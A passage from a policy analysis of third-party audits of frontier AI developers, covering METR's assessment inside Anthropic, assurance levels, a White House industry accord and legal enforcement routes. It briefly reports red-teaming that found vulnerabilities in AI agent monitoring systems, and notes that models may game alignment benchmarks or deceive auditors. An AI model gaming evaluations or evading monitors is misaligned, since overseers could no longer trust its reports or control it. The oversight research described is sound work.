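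This works only if the government can tell that the risk has halved. Trout proposes that it survey experts, including those who work for the developers, using a scoring method that rewards answers more common than the respondents predicted. The method is supposed to encourage honesty, but it can't supply knowledge the experts don't have. If they put the risk at 0.01% when it was 0.1%, the first year's fee would be $70 million instead of $700 million.

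## Outside audits of frontier AI companies as now practised

Someone has to look inside an AI developer before anyone can price its risks or judge whether they are acceptable. A few outside bodies already do this by invitation, but people use "audit" for at least three kinds of work: testing one model, certifying that a company has an orderly system for managing AI, and examining a whole company using non-public information. A company can do well in one kind of audit and still have serious problems that another would reveal.

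### Testing one model

Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR tested how well the model could do AI research, and it published a summary in September 2026 (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run the model on its own tasks, such as an open-ended research project. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

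Ten days of testing can be enough to find a dangerous ability in a model, but it is less useful for showing that the model has none, because a tester with more time or better tools might have found one. The result also applies only to the version that METR tested.

### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The company decides which of its activities its AI management system will cover. It then assesses the risks, considers how its AI could affect people and society, and chooses controls from a list, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping records about data. It must justify any control it leaves out, audit itself regularly and correct the problems it finds.

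An outside certifier first reads the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. A general standard for auditing management systems bars certifiers from selling consulting on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about the technology.

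National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching them work. Britain's is UKAS, which the government appointed. In the United States, a private nonprofit, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, does much of this work. The accreditors also review one another under international agreements. Certifiers therefore have more supervision than most AI evaluators, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier knows when the accreditor is watching.

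Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman issued the certificate and now also audits AI agents under AIUC-1.

Suppose a developer's procedures require it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and require a committee to review the result. A certifier would look for the test records and the committee's minutes. It would not normally repeat the test, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer could keep its certificate even if the test was too easy, or if the committee followed every step and then accepted a high risk. The certificate might not cover unreleased research models. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company is organised, which matters to a business choosing a supplier, but it does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

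### Examining the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest proposal for the third kind of audit. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The paper's 48 authors include Ball, Weil and Trout, and staff from METR and other organisations that could do the auditing, though not every author endorses every claim.

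Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work of two kinds. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and four types of risk:

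- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system, including loss of human control
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. They left out broader social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to AI.

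Their main reason for examining the company rather than a single model is that an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is safe while the company's own staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. Connecting a system to a new tool can also make an earlier finding out of date. Even the best filters on a public product offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs the model elsewhere. Auditors should therefore study a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together.

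Such audits can be more or less thorough, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Typical access | Confidence in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; selected documents and interviews | The auditor can catch some errors but relies heavily on the company's statements |
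| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems; computing records, safety documents and interviews across departments | The auditor can check more claims directly but could still miss deliberate deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internal workings of all models; authority to examine any area of concern | The auditor can find subtler errors and has a better chance of detecting deception |
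| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | The auditor can rule out significant deception |

A level describes how confident an auditor can be in the findings, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed new technology.

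### Why private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing because they expect governments to struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. The government already regulates companies and makes national security policy, and if it did all the auditing too, nobody else would be able to contradict it. The dispute over Fable strengthens this argument, because an outside auditor with access to both sides' tests could have reported who was right.

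Brundage and colleagues think private auditors need outside supervision. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, and punish negligent auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for easy terms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

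Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This fits the view of Stein and colleagues that public bodies should take part directly in the most critical tests. The case for private auditors is stronger for large-scale work, such as checking a company's records throughout the year.

A different objection is that nobody yet knows what a frontier auditor should check against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.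 Cotra's objection is weaker for information security and for simple factual claims, such as whether a company ran a test it reported. For loss of control, an audit in 2026 is mostly an expert's opinion, and readers need to see the evidence to judge it.

### From reading reports to working inside

Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on sabotage risk from Anthropic's models among the first AAL-1 audits. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

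METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

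Other work has focused on a single safeguard. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

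The terms of access have changed too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, the team's six members use company hardware and a company workspace, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks.

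### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training methods, computing power and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

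METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the limit to well-specified tasks.

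The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's newer models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

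METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

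These conclusions deserve some weight despite the large uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with the findings. This is only modest confirmation, because Anthropic supplied the data.

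### Where METR and the August risk report disagreed

The assessment let METR check what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the acceleration threshold in the company's safety policy.

In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

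METR had read both versions, so it could see that the public sentence gave readers the wrong impression. An auditor who checked only whether the sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than two.

Even with METR's estimates, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn. The policy sets the threshold at twice the pace of progress the company would expect without much help from AI. Suppose AI caused 80% of the increase in pace. If the current pace is twice the old one, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one and the threshold 2.4 times, so Anthropic would fall short. If the current pace is three times the old one, the pace without AI would be 1.4 times the old one and the threshold 2.8 times, so Anthropic would have crossed it. METR considered both paces possible. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read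 the same assessment and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The measurements that might settle the matter are probably among those that Anthropic removed.

### What METR could publish and what it could not compel

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

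Anthropic had a serious reason to redact details of how it speeds up its research. Rivals could use them to do the same, which would make the race between developers faster and perhaps more dangerous. But disclosure would also cost Anthropic money, and the company alone decided which details were too sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than a commercial lead.

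METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used these rights to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. A company could prevent this with a contract that kept the redactions secret.

METR and Anthropic planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report this, but it could not demand the records or make Anthropic complete the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says the public should be able to track how computing power is allocated, and it plans to have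 outside evaluators monitor this. Whether Anthropic lets them finish will be a good test of the new access.

Members of Parliament, like ordinary readers, have been unable to get the unredacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for it in November. White refused on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that keeping secrets from competitors was no reason to keep them from a committee that would read them in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the material.

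Byrne's suggestion is a sensible way to reduce the problem, because somebody can check METR's interpretation of the evidence without making that evidence public. As with the repeat readings in Gujarat, a second group of experts, perhaps from a government institute, could review the unredacted assessment and report whether they reached the same conclusions. A parliamentary committee would also need help from such experts.

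### How much assurance the assessment gives

Placing METR's assessment on the four-level scale is a matter of judgement. Its access was close to AAL-2, because METR spent months inside the company, studied internal data and interviewed staff. Its scope was closer to AAL-1, because METR investigated one question rather than every major risk and did not carry out the planned check of computing allocation. METR also depended on data from Anthropic, and nothing it has published suggests that it could have detected a determined attempt to deceive it.

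METR's work is probably best described as a partial AAL-2 audit of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. It provides much less assurance about whether the company as a whole is safe. For example, poor protection against the theft of Anthropic's models would not have affected any of METR's conclusions. The team with employee-like access may be able to do a fuller AAL-2 audit, but an AAL-3 audit would also require authority to investigate anything that worried the team.

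### Who pays, and who could do the work

Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has accepted similar help from other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's funding comes from other sources. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

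METR doesn't lose a fee when it criticises a developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a developer can still deny it access, which it needs for this kind of work. METR acknowledged in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. There are so few frontier developers that if even two refuse an evaluator access, it can't assess a large share of them.

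Individual staff members can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Donations can help a nonprofit meet that condition, but meeting it is harder for a large consulting firm. Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner, under an agreement announced in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Anthropic provides a small part of Accenture's income, but, as with Arthur Andersen and Enron, that matters less than whether the people who write the evaluation would suffer if it damaged the partnership.

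Nobody knows how many qualified auditors exist, because no established body accredits them for frontier AI. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, while a few had more. Few organisations have since worked inside a leading developer and published their findings.

Outside audits may not need very many people. If one question takes two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, answering ten such questions at each of five developers every year would take around 30 full-time staff. Donors or a modest levy on developers could pay for even several times that number. It would be harder to find people who understand frontier research, have no stake in a developer, and can earn the trust of companies that fear leaks.

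### If a company ends the arrangement

METR works at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could presumably withdraw. METR could then say that it had lost access, which would embarrass a company that has publicly promised stronger outside assessment and is preparing to sell shares. But METR would have no legal right to return, and its existing findings would soon be out of date. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress in one, an assessment becomes obsolete about twice as fast as before. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be in a stronger position, because a very large developer that refused it access could face daily fines.

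A company could reduce scrutiny without dismissing its evaluator by cancelling one check, delaying records or redacting a little more each time. Anthropic's decision to drop the computing check became public because METR was free to report it. An evaluator with a more restrictive contract might have had to leave it out.

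## The White House accord: voluntary pledges with hired auditors

METR examined Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic invited it. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies met President Trump at the White House and promised that each company would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. No law backs the promise, but Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, Reuters).

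### What the companies signed

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, another Musk company, in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

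Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It will also make sure that the models don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
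4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and oversee their work.

The signatories left open the possibility of making the commitments law later. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord is public, unlike the testing framework from Trump's June order. Three weeks before the accord, a coalition was still asking him to release that framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

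The accord's layers resemble the way large American companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, managers assess their own financial controls, an outside auditor gives an opinion on them, and a board committee oversees the auditor. The act also sets requirements that the accord lacks. The auditor must judge the controls against a recognised framework and can't sell the client certain other services. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years, an oversight board inspects the auditor's work, and the company must tell investors about any serious weakness in its controls.

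Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the result a "self-regulatory framework". But the six companies did not agree on a common safety standard, so the accord is weaker than the usual industry self-regulation. It is closer to each company governing itself, with an outside check on whether it follows its own rules.

### Dates without definitions

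The accord set no deadlines; those came from the administration's AI task force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The task force met the six companies on December 3, and that evening the White House published the dates they had agreed on. The first two columns of the table below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

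| Deadline | Commitment | Still up to the company |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what independence means, how deep the audit goes and who reads it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline is |
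| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether to tell anyone outside what the committee found |

The dates are an improvement because they make some of these promises easy to check. The White House's list of commitments didn't name any auditors, but on January 1 anyone can ask Google or Meta who its auditor is.

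Anthropic may be able to meet the deadline without hiring anybody new, since it announced in October that it was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio. It is unclear whether METR counts. Under the accord, companies need only "partner" with an auditor or "evaluator", which describes METR's unpaid work quite well. But under the December list, each company hires an auditor. If METR doesn't qualify because Anthropic doesn't pay it, the rule would exclude it for one of the features that make it independent.

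Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the board committee is supposed to meet, and the minimum standards under review might be only a few days old. METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. So in January the committees can review plans and perhaps some early results, but probably not a finished audit of any depth. The companies also haven't said how deep they intend the audits to be, although they could have used Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels to specify this.

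The phrase "operating as intended" matters more than any of the dates, because a control can meet that standard and still be too weak. Suppose a developer intends a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If an auditor finds that it blocks 91%, the auditor can accurately report that the control is operating as intended, even though the model would still answer 9% of those requests. The auditor could volunteer an opinion that 90% is too low, but the accord doesn't call for one.

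The board committee raises a similar problem. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him, and the accord doesn't protect them. OpenAI's safety and security committee has firmer support because two state officials now have an interest in its powers. The committee was OpenAI's own idea, but as part of the terms for letting the company restructure in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee could halt a model's release.

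### The pledge of 2023

The White House had tried something like this before. In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outside experts attack their models before release, to protect model weights from theft, to help people recognise AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

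The reaction in 2023 was much like that in 2026. Common Dreams quoted Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who welcomed the safeguards but said that "voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". A representative of another group called the commitments a first step and asked for enforceable requirements.

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%.

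Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero means that a company published nothing to show that it was protecting its weights, though it may still have protected them. Companies have decent reasons to be discreet about security, since a detailed description would also help a thief. The study therefore measures how well the public could verify the commitments, not how well the companies kept them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues mainly recommend that a company that makes a public commitment also disclose how it is meeting it, in a form that others can verify.

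An outside auditor is especially useful for security, because it could inspect a company's security measures in private and then announce whether they were adequate without describing them. The 2026 accord provides for an auditor, which is a real advance on 2023, but the reports go to the board committee and the accord doesn't require anyone to announce the results. It also drops some of what the earlier pledge covered. Its four layers don't specifically mention protecting model weights from theft, and they include no equivalent of the promise to report publicly on models' abilities and limits.

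Anyone who repeats the study in 2028 will be able to score whether each company met the accord's procedural commitments, such as announcing a roadmap, but may learn less about safety itself than Wang and colleagues did.

### Praise and criticism

The administration presented the lack of regulation as the point of the accord. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Earlier in September, David Sacks had played down fears about AI, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

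Founders and investors at a technology festival in San Francisco in October were "ebullient" about the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Most of them run or fund companies that did not sign the accord, so they had much less to lose from it than from a statute.

One argument for the accord is that it took effect on the day it was signed, whereas Congress has passed no frontier AI law and is unlikely to pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends. The accord also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, and puts most of the leading American developers under the same four promises at once. That partly addresses the collective action problem that led Anthropic to give up its pause commitment. Nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, so six companies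 each trying a different approach might teach lawmakers something, if somebody publishes what happened.

The accord is comparable to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which seems to have achieved little without penalties. The accord adds an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but it has no more power to punish than Responsible Care.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, makes the most direct criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler does accept a role for industry in writing standards. In July, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he urged governments to accept AI executives' proposal for a shared standards body,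 provided that governments and civil society took part and that somebody could enforce the results. The accord meets neither condition.

Audit firms have a different complaint. Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors, a gap described in her article's headline as a "giant loophole". She is right that the accord contains no check on auditors, and evidence from Gujarat's factories and from credit ratings suggests that this matters a great deal. But Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Restricting the work to accredited firms would benefit Schellman and might exclude METR, which has far more experience inside frontier developers but no accreditation for that work from an established body. Requiring repeat checks on a sample of every auditor's findings would address the loophole without favouring either.

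The large accounting firms are interested too. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, written for EY, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advise directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells assurance services and has for many years audited the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its independence would be in question if it also audited Meta's AI controls. It knows the company and has a reputation to protect, but it also has a large client to keep happy. Securities rules would limit some of what EY could do for an audit client, but the accord doesn't address this conflict of interest.

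### How a promise could become enforceable

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that simply fails to hire an auditor by December 31 will probably face nothing worse than bad publicity, but American law often punishes companies for lying about their voluntary promises.

The broadest of these laws is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in business. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it concerns something that would affect customers' choices and is likely to mislead those who are behaving reasonably. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

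Suppose a developer announces that an independent auditor has confirmed that its safeguards work, when the auditor told the board that the main filter had failed half its tests. If a hospital bought the product because of the announcement, the developer misled it about an existing fact, and the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be harder if the developer said in December that it would hire an auditor and hadn't done so by March. A broken promise isn't automatically a deception, so the FTC would probably need to show that the company never meant to keep it or went on advertising it after giving up. The accord's text would help the FTC a little, because the companies wrote that they would develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which sounds like something they wanted customers to rely on.

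A company could also escape by openly withdrawing from the accord. The FTC could still pursue it over statements it made before withdrawing, but could not normally make it keep a promise it had publicly abandoned.

This process turned a voluntary promise by Facebook, now Meta, into a legal duty. No law required Facebook to offer its users the privacy settings it advertised. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order, which became final in 2012, required it to have an independent firm assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

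The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook hired as its assessor, did not catch the Cambridge Analytica scandal. PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on a huge number of Facebook users without their permission. Auditors under the accord have much the same task PwC had, which is to judge whether a company's own controls are operating properly.

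In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order and wrote a stricter one. The new order let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and it required the assessor to gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers said. It also required an independent board committee to oversee privacy, whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own. These terms, which the FTC adopted only after seven years and a scandal, are close to the definitions missing from the accord's third and fourth layers.

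### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is already investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed sending both companies subpoenas over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

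A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't show that either company broke the law. The investigation also began before anyone signed the accord, so it can't have started as an attempt to enforce the agreement.

The outcome of the case is more speculative. The FTC could close it, sue, or negotiate an order like Facebook's, which could require outside assessments on terms the agency sets. If either company's statements about its safeguards turned out to be false, the other signatories would also see that safety claims carry legal risk. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general power over deception. The large penalties come when a company breaks an order, as Facebook did.

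Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is also a vice chairman of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines, and he attended the meeting. He therefore knows what the companies promised, but he may be reluctant to announce that a voluntary deal he helped arrange on the president's behalf has failed. State attorneys general could act instead, because most states have their own laws against deceptive business practices.

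### Contracts and investors

The federal government could also make the promises binding by writing them into its contracts with the companies. An agency could require a developer to have an independent audit every year and hand over the result. A developer that then lied about the audit to get paid could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Employees who know about a fraud can bring the case themselves and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, which denied wrongdoing, paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented how well it met the cybersecurity terms of its federal contracts.

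This would be a strong tool because it would reward the people most likely to know that an audit was a sham. But it would cover only companies that wanted the government's business, and only the promises that officials wrote into the contract. The accord itself is not such a contract.

A company that sells shares to the public may not mislead investors about matters that would affect their decisions, which can include safety. This applies whether or not the government buys anything from the company. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings.

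Among the signatories, this matters most now for Anthropic, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. If its prospectus contained a materially false statement about an audit, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts and plans doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague aspirations such as "we are committed to safety", but the company could be liable for a specific statement such as "an independent auditor found no serious weaknesses" if it were false.

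However, securities law would compensate shareholders, not the people injured by an unsafe model. It also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible, because a developer that never mentions its auditor's findings is much harder to sue over them. The accord allows developers to share those findings only with their boards.
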